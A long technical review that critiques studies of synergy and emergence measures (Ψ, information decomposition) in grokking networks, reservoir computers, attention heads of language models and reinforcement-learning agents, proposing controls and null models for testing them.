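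The researchers attribute grokking to synergistic interactions among neurons, but they didn't compare their scores with a known algorithm. Their networks weren't transformers, so the published algorithm may not apply to them in detail. When they trained the most synergistic groups of neurons separately, these groups learned the task. However, they concede that the remaining neurons performed similarly in the networks with a clear synergy peak, which weakens the case that synergy identified the neurons that mattered. Their estimator also rescales each variable and then assumes a bell-curve relationship between them, so it could miss joint codes such as XOR.

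Riedl and Rosas cite this work as partial support for their conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy, which should come abruptly when the network generalises. The timing doesn't fit well, because synergy in Clauw and colleagues' networks was already falling as accuracy on new examples rose. That timing is closer to that of the reverse-engineered transformer, where the important learning came before the jump, but nobody seems to have measured synergy and run the two frequency-removal tests on the same network. Doing so would be one of the most informative tests available, because the frequency-removal tests show when the algorithm forms and researchers could check whether synergy changes at that point.

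### A protocol

No single control is enough, because a measure can pass one for the wrong reason. Four versions of the three-unit system cover the main ways this can happen. In two of them the units hold a split bit, and in the other two they form a relay, each copying the one before. In each pair, the output depends on the units in one version but not in the other.

| System | Whole minus sum of units | Effect of removing one unit |
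|---|---|---|
| Split bit, output reads it | +1 bit | Output falls to guessing |
| Split bit, output ignores it | +1 bit | None |
| Relay, output reads it | −2 bits | Output falls to guessing |
| Relay, output ignores it | −2 bits | None |

The information score separates the split bit from the relay, and removal separates what the network uses from what it ignores. Neither can do the other's job. A full test of a measure could then run as follows:

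1. Write down which claim the measure is supposed to test: that no single unit carries the information, that the units interact, or that the network uses it.
2. Work out the correct score for each control before running anything. Include the four systems above, the units that never interact, and an untrained copy of the network under study.
3. Vary the strength of the effect. For joint information, add errors to the split bit and check for scores near 1, 0.43, 0.20 and 0.03 bits. For interaction, increase the coupling between two units from zero.
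4. Run several measures on the same data, including a second redundancy rule and something simple, such as each unit's mutual information with the answer. If the simple measure does as well, the complicated one has added nothing.
5. Fix the failure criteria in advance, and report every control, including the ones that the measure failed.

The third step needs care because a score may not rise in a straight line. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) varied the strength of group interactions in models that also had pairwise ones, and found that synergy depended on the balance between the two in a complicated, non-linear way. Calculating the expected curve for each control is therefore safer than assuming that more interaction means a higher score.

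Reasonable failure criteria could be simple. A measure of joint information fails if it gives the error-free split bit less than 0.9 bits, or gives any pair of that bit's units more than 0.05 bits. A measure of interaction fails if it scores units that never interact above zero by more than the margin of error. Ψ and MMI synergy can be shown to fail this test without collecting data, so a researcher who wants to show interaction needs a different measure. A measure of use fails if its score is the same whether or not the output depends on the units. Any measure computed only from recordings of those units must fail this test.

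A measure that works on controls this small may not work on a network with thousands of units. Chemists have a similar problem with messy samples, so they add a known amount of a substance to the sample and check how much of it their instrument detects. A researcher could do the same by adding three neurons to the trained network, splitting a random bit among them, and connecting them to the output in some copies but not in others. A colleague who doesn't know which copies have the connection could then run the analysis. If the measure can't find the added bit, its failure to find anything else in that network is little evidence that nothing else is there.

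## Test whether the network uses the information: reservoir computers

Recordings of a network's units can't show whether the network uses the information they contain. To test this, researchers have to change the network and see how its emergence score and performance change. Tolle and colleagues did this with reservoir computers in the March 2026 issue of *Patterns*, and found that Ψ and forecasting accuracy tend to rise together. It is harder to determine whether emergence makes the forecasts accurate.

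### How a reservoir computer makes a forecast

A reservoir computer feeds its input into a recurrent network with fixed connections, called the reservoir. A linear readout then computes the output as a weighted sum of the units' values. Training adjusts only the readout weights, so it takes a single regression. This also lets a researcher change how the output uses the units without rewiring the reservoir.

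Tolle and colleagues used reservoirs of 100 units with three inputs and three outputs. At each step, a unit's new value is 99.5% its old value and 0.5% the output of a function that squeezes its combined inputs into the range from −1 to 1. If a unit is at 0.2 and the function gives 0.8, the unit moves only to 0.203. The units therefore change slowly, and so does any sum of them with fixed weights, unless those weights are large.

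The networks had to forecast six chaotic systems, each with three variables. One was the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection from 1963, and the others were five of the 19 simple systems that J. C. Sprott published in 1994. Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system. In the Lorenz system, a small error grows roughly 90-fold over the 1,000 steps that each forecast covered. The procedure went like this:

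1. Feed the network 500 steps of a system to let it settle, then 2,000 more, and fit the readout to predict each next state from the current unit values.
2. Feed in the first 500 steps of a new series from the same system.
3. Cut off the outside input and give the network its own forecast as input for 1,000 steps.
4. Compare the forecast with the true series to get the loss, and with the units' activity to get Ψ.

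The whole-network variable was the forecast, so Ψ compared how much information the forecast and the 100 single units each provided about the forecast one step later. The network itself computes the forecast and then uses it, which is not true of the sum of units that never interact.

### What went up together

Tolle and colleagues evolved ten populations of 100 networks for 3,000 generations, selecting for low loss. They evolved ten more populations from the same starting points, selecting for high Ψ. Each generation was one contest between two randomly chosen networks, after which the loser's settings could change slightly or be replaced by the winner's. Only five settings evolved: the strength and number of the reservoir's connections, the strength of the input, a constant added to the input, and a penalty on large readout weights.

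Selecting for low loss also raised Ψ, and selecting for high Ψ also lowered the loss. The correlations between loss and Ψ were significant in every population, but any two averages that drift steadily over 3,000 generations will correlate strongly, so the tiny p-values add little evidence. The consistent direction across all six systems is more persuasive.

The second result doesn't show that a search for emergence alone would produce a forecaster, because regression still fitted every network's readout to the forecasting task when evolution selected for Ψ. Selecting for Ψ also caused occasional spikes in the loss, especially once Ψ exceeded the levels reached by networks selected for low loss.

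Next, the researchers drew 4,000 random combinations of settings and made 100 forecasts with each combination in every system. They counted a forecast as successful if its loss was below 1, and as emergent if Ψ was above zero. Emergent forecasts were more likely to succeed in all six systems, with a median chance of success above 0.8. In four of the Sprott systems (B, G, K and R), forecasts without a positive Ψ usually failed. A positive Ψ was much less necessary in the Lorenz system and Sprott A.

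Another experiment kept one network's settings fixed and varied the amount of training data from 10 to 2,000 steps. More data lowered the loss and made a positive Ψ more likely. Fixing the settings makes this cleaner evidence than the evolution experiments, but the forecasts still improved along with Ψ.

The most informative experiment shuffled the trained readout weights among the units, so each output kept the same weights but applied them to the wrong units. The table compares trained with shuffled readouts over 100 repetitions on the Lorenz system. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

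| Network's settings | Shuffling raised the loss by | Shuffling lowered Ψ by |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for low loss | 1.70 | 3.47 |
| Selected for high Ψ | 1.00 | 5.96 |

In the network selected for high Ψ, trained readouts nearly always had a positive Ψ and shuffled ones never did. Shuffling also lowered Ψ more in that network than in the other, but raised the loss less. Effect sizes depend on how much the results vary, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that a larger drop in Ψ causes a larger rise in loss.

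Two further results were weaker. The researchers tested whether selecting for emergence on one system helps on others, using four of the systems and various mixtures of emergence and success as the goal. Selecting for success alone usually worked best on the original system. On the other systems, selecting for emergence helped in some cases but not others. The only mention of this in the article's highlights is that it "can enhance performance", which is true but omits the cases where it didn't help.

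They also wired reservoirs using a map of connections between 100 regions of the human brain, averaged over scans of 100 people. Randomly wired reservoirs performed just as well and were just as likely to have a positive Ψ, so the link between Ψ and performance doesn't depend on brain-like wiring.

### What counted as success and as emergence

The threshold for success was lenient. The loss is the average error, in units of the true series' standard deviation, with weights that fall from 1 at the first step to about 0.37 at the last and average 0.63. A constant forecast equal to the true series' average would therefore have a loss of at most 0.66 and count as a success.

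A forecast that moved realistically but was unrelated to the true series would typically have a loss of about 0.7, which would still count as a success. A loss below 1 mostly means that the forecast stayed in the right range, not that it followed the system's path. This weakens the analysis of the 4,000 random settings and the transfer and wiring comparisons, but not the results that used the loss itself.

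The researchers acknowledge a problem with the other threshold, which is that a Ψ of zero or less is inconclusive. This is especially true with 100 units, where Ψ can subtract shared information 99 times too often. The results therefore show that success often required a positive Ψ, not that it often required emergence.

Tolle and colleagues suggest that this may have hidden part of the effect, so the true link could be stronger. It could equally be weaker, because if many failed forecasts were emergent but had a negative Ψ, emergence would predict success less well than it seems to. Sas and colleagues' proposed correction would help to check this.

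The definition of necessity changed between versions of the study. The preprint by Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024), *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, defined it as the share of successful forecasts that were emergent. The published version defines it as the share of non-emergent forecasts that failed. The two measures can differ a lot when success is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 forecasts are emergent and 9 of those succeed, while 9 of the other 90 also succeed. The preprint's measure is 0.5, because half of the successes had no positive Ψ, but the published measure is 0.9, because 81 of the 90 non-emergent forecasts failed.

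Both measures identify the same four systems, so the result doesn't depend on the change of definition. The preprint left out about a tenth of the settings because they never produced a success or never produced a positive Ψ. It also suggested that networks rely more on emergence in harder tasks. The published version tested this with two measures of how unpredictable each system is and found no consistent pattern. It also added a check for bias in the estimates of Ψ, which matters because each forecast has only 1,000 steps.

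### Which way the causation runs

If a network forecasts well for reasons unrelated to emergence, its forecast would still tend to have a high Ψ, because the systems it forecasts are smooth. A trajectory of the Lorenz system takes roughly 150 steps to complete a loop, and successive values of each variable have a correlation above 0.999. For normally distributed variables, a correlation that high means each value carries more than 3 nats of information about the next. In a forecast that follows such a system, each value must also closely predict the next, which raises the first term of Ψ. Good forecasting may therefore cause a high Ψ rather than result from it.

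The published version contains some evidence that smoothness isn't the whole explanation. Smoothness explains why the forecast became easier to predict from its own earlier values as evolution lowered the loss, but not why it became harder to predict from single units.

The better forecasts and the higher Ψ could have a common cause. Some settings make the units move almost in step, which gives the readout few distinct signals to use and makes Ψ strongly negative. Settings that keep the units varied and stable would improve the forecasts and raise Ψ even if neither affected the other. Tolle and colleagues accept that they may have optimised a hidden variable of this kind.

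A good readout probably does not need the reservoir's units to interact, either. In *Illuminating the black box of reservoir computing*, Metzner, Kinfe and colleagues (2026) gave a reservoir of 50 units a two-input classification task in which the correct class depended on where the inputs fell on a patchwork grid. The reservoir reached about 96.5% accuracy even with every connection between units removed, because each unit responded differently to the inputs and the readout combined their responses. But networks whose units connected only to themselves completely failed a task that required memory.

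Forecasting resembles both tasks in some ways. The current values of a Lorenz or Sprott system determine what comes next, so in principle the network needs no memory of earlier values. But during a forecast, the network's output becomes its next input, so the units influence one another through the readout even if they have no other connections. We therefore know that the units interact in these experiments because of this feedback, not because Ψ is positive.

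The study also measured only first-order emergence, so pairs or small groups of units might predict the forecast well. Since each system has only three variables, a few units that respond to them in different ways could be enough.

### How much the shuffled readout settles

Tolle and colleagues offer two arguments that the relationship is causal. One is that Ψ and success were correlated across the random settings as well as during evolution. This rules out the possibility that the evolutionary search alone created the correlation, but a hidden variable that depends on the settings would produce it in both cases.

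Their other, better argument uses shuffled readouts. If slow units were enough to produce a positive Ψ, shuffled readouts should have one too, because they add up the same kind of slow units. In the network selected for high Ψ, shuffled readouts never had a positive Ψ. The researchers conclude that the emergence probably reflects information relevant to the task, and that it isn't merely a result of the forecast resembling its own past.

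The first half of that conclusion is correct, but the second doesn't follow. Suppose two slow signals, A and B, each have a correlation of 0.99 between one step and the next, and A's swings are ten times as large as B's. Unit 1 holds A + B, and unit 2 holds 2A. If the task is to report B, the correct readout is unit 1 minus half of unit 2. Swapping the weights gives unit 2 minus half of unit 1, which is mostly A.

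| Readout | Output about its next value | Unit 1 about that value | Unit 2 about that value | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1.96 | 0.005 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Swapped weights | 1.96 | 1.65 | 1.93 | −1.62 |

Swapping the weights makes Ψ drop sharply, even though the output predicts itself exactly as well as before. Ψ is rightly positive for the correct readout, which needs both units to recover B. But the drop comes from the size of the signals, not their relevance to the task. If the task were to report A, half of unit 2's value would be a perfect readout, and its Ψ would be −1.76.

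Something similar may happen in a real reservoir. A random set of weights will mostly pick up the largest changes in activity, which many units share, while a trained readout can cancel those out and recover small differences between units. Metzner and colleagues report from their earlier work that even calm reservoirs can support accurate classification if the readout uses such subtle features. The shuffling result would then be good evidence that trained readouts combine information across units, but not that reservoir computers forecast well because the information is spread out.

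Shuffling also changes too much at once. It ruins the forecast. The forecast is the network's next input, so ruining it probably changes the units' activity as well. Ψ and accuracy could therefore both fall without either causing the other.

Tolle and colleagues say that their study doesn't prove causation, although their conclusion describes a "(causal) bidirectional relationship". The experiments don't rule out that synergy is a by-product, though Riedl and Rosas take the study to suggest that selection favours synergy for computation. Riedl and Rosas also distinguish detecting synergy from identifying it as a cause, and the evidence here supports only detection.

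### Separating the explanations

A follow-up study, *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), partly tests whether the network uses the information. It trained a narrow layer, called a bottleneck, between a reservoir of 500 units and the readout. The network learned three chaotic systems, each hidden in ten noisy measurements, and was then tested on predicting three new ones. The whole-network variable was a three-number summary of the bottleneck. Without the bottleneck, the network learned its training data but failed on new systems.

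During training, the loss fell steadily while Ψ fell at first and then rose. This counts against the simplest version of the smoothness explanation, in which Ψ should rise whenever the predictions improve. Ψ may have fallen early because the bottleneck first learned large signals that many units share, and only later the smaller differences between those units. However, Rajpal and Goodman report Ψ relative to its size at the start of training, and with 500 units Ψ may have been negative throughout.

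Their best idea was to analyse the two terms of Ψ separately. They adjusted the sampling so that every system stopped resembling its past after the same number of steps, and divided each term by how predictable the true system was. They then tested how the terms related to the loss, controlling for differences between systems. Networks whose summaries predicted themselves better had lower losses. Among networks whose summaries predicted themselves equally well, losses were lower when single units carried less information about the summary.

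So spreading information across units is associated with better predictions even after allowing for smoothness. Variety among the units could still explain both, since varied units would help the readout and each would carry less information on its own. The bottleneck experiment doesn't rule this out, because removing the bottleneck changes both how much the network compresses its inputs and how emergent its summary is. Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalising to new systems.

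A better replacement for shuffling would keep the output smooth but make it useless as a forecast. A researcher could drive a reservoir with real Lorenz data, so that the readout has no effect on the units, and fit two readouts to the same activity. One would predict the next value, and the other would reproduce the value from 50 steps earlier. If both fits are accurate, the two outputs are equally smooth and equally predictable from their own past. If they also have a similar Ψ, then Ψ has little to do with forecasting. If the forecast's Ψ is consistently higher, at several delays and in several systems, then Ψ is linked to forecasting.

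Even that would leave the question of cause. Testing it requires changing how the units divide up the information without changing what they hold jointly. Tolle and colleagues consider it infeasible to alter emergence specifically, because it depends on so many features of a network's dynamics, but it is possible in a network built for the purpose. In the two-unit example, unit 1 could hold only B and unit 2 only A. Together they would contain exactly what they did before, and the readout could still report B perfectly, but Ψ would fall from 1.95 to 0.

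If each unit also had independent noise of the same size, the version with no emergence would do slightly better, because its readout would pick up noise from one unit instead of two. Larger reservoirs might behave differently, since each unit applies its own nonlinear function and the way information is divided among units could affect what the network computes next. An experiment could test this by comparing reservoirs that hold the same total information about the next state but differ in how much of it single units carry. If the more emergent reservoirs still forecast better, that would be the first good evidence that emergence helps them forecast.

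## Judge the evidence from language models and reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can rearrange what each unit carries in a small network such as a reservoir computer, but studies of larger networks have to rely on recordings, ablation and extra training. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They report that the middle layers of language models form a "synergistic core", which develops during training and matters more to performance than the other layers do. Rosas and Mediano, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to develop Ψ.

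### A core in the middle layers

The researchers gave each model 60 short prompts, from grammar corrections to poems, and recorded its activity while it wrote 100 tokens in reply to each. The analysis went like this:

1. At each token, record the size of every attention head's output, meaning the length of the vector it produces.
2. For each pair of heads, decompose the information that the two current sizes carry about the two sizes at the next token.
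3. Average each head's synergy over all its pairs, and do the same for its redundancy.
4. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

The units were attention heads in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and expert blocks in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Across these models, the difference in ranks was highest in the middle layers and lowest near the input and output. An earlier study of the human brain used the same approach and found a similar division, with redundancy highest in regions for sensing and movement.

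The study's "synergy" is the synergy-to-synergy term, one of sixteen in the time-lagged decomposition. It should capture information that is available only from the two units together, both now and at the next token. The methods section gives Williams and Beer's redundancy rule, whereas Riedl and Rosas say that the study used MMI. MMI seems more likely, since Rosas worked on both papers, but either rule gives synergy between units that only store their own values.

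Because each head's score is the difference between two ranks, the scores add up to zero across a model. Every model therefore has a most synergistic group of heads, however little synergy it contains. The ranks show only that heads in the middle layers place higher in the synergy ranking than in the other ranking. This is not enough to support the paper's description of those layers as "dominated" by synergy.

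Measuring a head's activity by the size of its output leaves out the direction, which holds most of the content. A head might write one vector for "Mary" and another of equal length for "John", and so determine the model's answer while its recorded activity never changed. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they made this simplification and left out the ordinary blocks of neurons, which contain a large share of a model's weights. The study also can't show whether a group of neurons carries more than its individual neurons do, because heads and experts are large units.

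The time lag is also a problem. The decomposition compares one token with the next, but heads in early layers feed heads in later ones while the model processes a single token. Much of the integration the researchers hope to find therefore happens within one step of their recordings.

The most serious problem is that the score can rank heads by how slowly they change. As the earlier bell-curve example showed, units that never interact can have a high synergy-to-synergy term. For two unconnected heads, MMI makes this term equal to twice the information that the less predictable head's current size gives about its next size. The pair scores 0.09 nats if each head's successive sizes have a correlation of 0.3, and 0.45 nats if the correlation is 0.6.

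Suppose the second pair also responds to a shared input, so that the two sizes have a correlation of 0.9. Synergy falls to 0.27 nats and redundancy rises from 0 to 0.17, although neither head affects the other. A model would therefore show a synergistic core if its middle heads changed slowly and separately while its outer heads rose and fell together.

The study reports no test of this explanation against a null model, though one would take little compute. A researcher could pair one head's recording from one reply with another head's recording from a different reply, so that the two could not have interacted. If the middle layers still scored highest, interaction would not be the reason.

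A synergy score means little without a baseline, because some synergy would be unsurprising anyway. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (*Statistical Dark Matter*, 2026) drew systems at random and used the O-information to see whether synergy or redundancy dominated. With eight Gaussian variables, it took more than a thousand draws to find one system dominated by redundancy. Nobody knows whether synergy dominates real systems as often, and the O-information is a different measure from the one used on the attention heads.

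### The untrained model, the ablations and the fine-tuning

The best control in the core study uses Pythia-1B, a model whose developers saved copies throughout its training. In the earliest copies, the scores looked random, with no peak in the middle layers. The peak formed gradually during training, so neither the transformer design nor the arithmetic of the measure produces it alone. Slow change could still explain the peak, because training also alters how quickly each head's output varies. The control also covers only one model.

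To test whether the models depend on the core, the researchers switched off heads or experts from most to least synergistic, and compared this with switching them off in random order. They measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the intact model's, giving both models the intact model's text so that early differences couldn't accumulate. In all four models tested, switching off the most synergistic units first changed the probabilities more than using a random order.

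A second test used MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The researchers added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads, and in other runs to redundant or randomly chosen heads. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones. The paper graphs these drops but doesn't state their sizes in the text.

These tests are good evidence that the ranking finds heads the models need. But the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers, so layer position could explain the difference. A fairer control would remove the same number of randomly chosen heads from each of the layers containing the synergistic heads. If the synergistic heads still mattered more, their position couldn't explain it. Another useful control would rank heads by how slowly their outputs change.

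Other researchers have pruned middle layers without much loss, which seems to contradict the ablation results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the pruning studies used tasks that need little integration. This explanation is plausible and easy to test. Their own removal experiment used prompts ranging from correcting a verb to inventing a sport for Mars, but the published curves average over them. Separate curves would show whether removing synergistic heads does most of its damage on the demanding prompts.

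The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They used both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The choice of heads made no significant difference under supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

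The paper reports the gains as an effect size, Hedges' g, of about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. With five runs per group, the 95% confidence interval for 1.4 runs from roughly 0 to 2.8, so the advantage over random heads is quite uncertain. The advantage over redundant heads is much clearer, but g depends on how consistent the runs were and doesn't measure how many more problems the model solved. For each run, the researchers also reported the best of six checkpoints, chosen by its score on the same benchmark.

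The researchers interpret the difference between the two training methods as a sign that synergy helps generalisation but not memorisation. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because the two methods also used different training data. The fine-tuning comparison has the same problem with layers as the ablations, and the researchers don't report whether training the synergistic heads changed their synergy.

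### Replications and other ways of looking

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to an independent replication in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They applied the same decomposition to output sizes in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using ten school mathematics questions. They clearly state that they used MMI, a bell-curve estimator and a lag of one token. They also subtracted the scores themselves, which avoids the problem with ranks.

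Zhang and colleagues found the synergistic heads away from the outermost layers in all five models, but the synergistic region began early in the smallest Qwen model, synergistic and redundant heads alternated in Llama, and the pattern in Gemma was broad and noisy. They count any concentration in the interior layers as support, and few models would fail that test. When they used whole blocks of neurons as the units, the scores changed gradually with depth and the middle layers stood out less.

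The replication's removal experiment, on a Gemma model, agreed with the original study. Removing synergistic heads first lowered accuracy the most, removing redundant heads first lowered it the least, and random removal fell in between. Leaving out the first and last layers made the comparison a little fairer, but the experiment still didn't match heads by layer. Because the replication used the same measure as the original, it can confirm that the pattern recurs but not that the measure detects integration.

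In another experiment, which didn't use synergy, they wrote sequences with the same pattern in two separate vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a simple classifier to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary from what a layer adds to the residual stream, and tested it on the other vocabulary. The classifier worked best in the interior layers. This is decent evidence that these layers handle abstract patterns. It also strengthens the case for matching by layer, because if the interior layers do important work, any score that happens to peak there will pick out important heads.

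*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) takes a more direct approach, intervening on heads in GPT-2 whose roles researchers had already worked out. The task was to complete sentences of the Mary-and-John kind. The study used ten heads, so it could test all 1,024 combinations of which to leave working. Three of the heads had almost no effect when changed one at a time but contributed noticeably in pairs.

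The strongest synergy was between induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, and heads that suppress the repeated name. Their synergy score was 0.383 and their redundancy score 0.003. Because these scores come from changes in the output, they are better evidence of joint use than any statistic on recorded output sizes. However, they cover only one task and ten heads, and heads can interact in their effect on performance without involving synergistic information.

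*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) measured groups of three attention heads in the first layer of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and reported redundancy in every group. This fits the claim that early layers are redundant, but the rival measure would have to cover the middle layers to test for a core.

A result from biology appears to show the opposite. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the effects of removing features three at a time from a network trained on cell data. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the effects of the separate removals, and only 0.14% were larger. The study concludes that the network has redundancy and no gates that need several features at once.

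But a gate of that kind would produce the common result, as the joint system did in the earlier comparison of two units, because removing any one input stops the gate and removing the others has no further effect. True backups would produce the rare result, so the figures aren't evidence against joint computation.

### Agents that learn from rewards

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) tracked emergence during training in agents that learn by trial and error. The six environments ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a simple game in the style of Minecraft. In each environment, they trained ten agents with every combination of two learning algorithms and two network designs, one with memory and one without, for a total of 40 runs per environment.

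Every agent had a layer of 64 neurons just before the component that chooses its actions. Pigozzi and Levin describe these neurons as the parts and the layer's joint state as the whole. But their calculation splits the neurons into two halves according to how well they predict one another, averages each half, and decomposes the information in the two averages. The parts it compares are therefore averages over many neurons.

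Averaging two neurons can make their synergy disappear, as summing two ±1 units did earlier, because a single "part" then carries the product. Neurons that move in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The measure may still track something useful about the layer, but it can't show whether the layer carries information that its neurons lack.

The printed formula for mutual information is also wrong because it leaves out a logarithm. It gives −(1 − ρ²)/2 instead of −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.9, the printed formula gives −0.095 nats, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative. The correct value is 0.83 nats. This may be only a typesetting error, and anyone can check the public code to see whether the analysis used the correct formula.

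The number of checkpoints doesn't fit the description either. Saving the network every 5,000 steps in a run of a million steps would give 201 checkpoints, counting the start. The paper's total of 50,400 test episodes corresponds to 21 checkpoints, which would fit an interval of 50,000 steps. In that case, the first fifth of training, which the researchers used to forecast final reward, contains only five checkpoints. That is very few for estimating some of the forecast's inputs, such as the number of peaks.

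To see whether emergence moves in step with reward, they summarised each series of emergence scores with several descriptors, including its slope, spread and number of peaks. They reduced these to two dimensions and found the direction associated with higher reward. Global alignment compares that direction with the overall change from start to finish, and local alignment compares it with each small step. Both run from −1 to 1. Local alignment was never above 0.03, but global alignment varied widely:

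| Environment | Global alignment |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

A score near 1 doesn't mean that emergence rose as the agent improved, because the directions concern the whole set of descriptors. High scores are also common by chance in two dimensions, where two random directions score about 0.64 on average if the sign is ignored. The comparison with random projections is more informative, and causal emergence scored significantly higher than these projections. But it did not differ significantly from five standard measures, such as the entropy and the size of the layer's activity, so the alignment result gives no reason to prefer an emergence measure to a simpler one.

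In all six environments, a model trained on the emergence descriptors from the first fifth of each run predicted final reward better than the best single standard measure did. When Pigozzi and Levin combined the five standard measures, the combination predicted reward better than emergence in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding emergence to the combination improved the forecast in three environments and did not worsen it in the others.

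So emergence may add some information about how training will turn out, but the comparison omits the most obvious predictor, the reward the agent is already getting. Each environment's 40 runs also mix four combinations of algorithm and network, some of which probably learn better than others. If the emergence score differs between combinations, it could forecast reward by indicating which one produced the run. Forecasting within each combination would remove this problem, but ten runs are too few to do it well. Pigozzi and Levin say their results can't establish whether emergence drives learning.

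### Grokking, two years on

Clauw and colleagues' study of grokking was an early attempt to use synergy to anticipate a change in a network's behaviour. They trained five networks at each strength of weight decay, and the early peak in synergy varied with that strength. With weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose early, fell and rose again before accuracy on new examples improved. At 2, synergy had one larger peak, and generalisation followed sooner. At 10 and 50, synergy stayed lower and the networks never generalised.

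The results cover only a handful of settings, and Clauw and colleagues call for more models and proper statistical tests. Their synergy score is the most extreme value among the 968 combinations of three or more groups, drawn from ten groups of neurons. Choosing the most extreme value tends to pick out estimation errors as well as real synergy, so a peak could partly reflect a period when the estimates were noisier.

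The limited follow-up work hasn't settled the matter. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking* (2025) applied the O-information to tensor-network classifiers, a different kind of model, and computed it from the scores for three possible answers over the course of training. This can show changes in how the outputs vary together, but it doesn't test whether hidden neurons begin to cooperate.

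One explanation of grokking doesn't need synergy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, a circuit that memorises competes with a circuit that generalises, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted two new effects. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised stops generalising when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, late generalisation is only partial.

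Those successful predictions make it a stronger explanation than the synergy account. But researchers can compute a synergy score without first knowing the algorithm, whereas they usually find progress measures for grokking by studying the finished network and then going back to earlier checkpoints. A synergy score that reliably gave early warning would be useful even if synergy had no causal role.

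### How far each study climbs

Riedl and Rosas propose a ladder for claims about synergy. A study can detect synergy, localise it, identify it as a cause, control it, and use it to predict something new. They place the core study on every rung, and list their own conjectures as its predictions. A stricter reading, applied to all three lines of work, looks like this:

| Rung | Synergistic core | Reward-trained agents | Grokking |
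|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes, by a score that unconnected heads can also earn | Only between two averaged halves | A peak in the most extreme score |
| Localisation | The score peaks in the middle layers | Not attempted | Groups of neurons, but the rest learned about as well |
| Causal identification | The heads matter, but nobody has separated their synergy from their position | Not attempted | Inconclusive |
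| Control | Training these heads helps, with no check on whether synergy changed | Not attempted | Weight decay changes both synergy and generalisation |
| Prediction | Untested conjectures | Some success at forecasting reward | Early peaks in a few settings |

This placement differs from Riedl and Rosas's mostly because of what counts as the cause. Removing a synergistic head also removes any work it does that is unrelated to synergy. Identifying synergy as the cause would require redistributing information among units without changing the total, as in the reservoir computers, and nobody has done this in a language model. The agents' result also shows that the rungs don't have to be reached in order, since a score can predict reward without anyone knowing what it measures or whether it causes anything.

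The conjectures are still valuable because Riedl and Rosas say what would refute them. One conjecture is that models trained to reason at length need less synergy at each step because they can write down intermediate results and refer back to them. To test this, Riedl and Rosas propose comparing the difference between synergy and redundancy ranks in a reasoning model and a base model. Those differences average zero in every model, so the test can't show that one model has less synergy overall. That would require the raw scores and a null model to remove what unconnected heads would score anyway.
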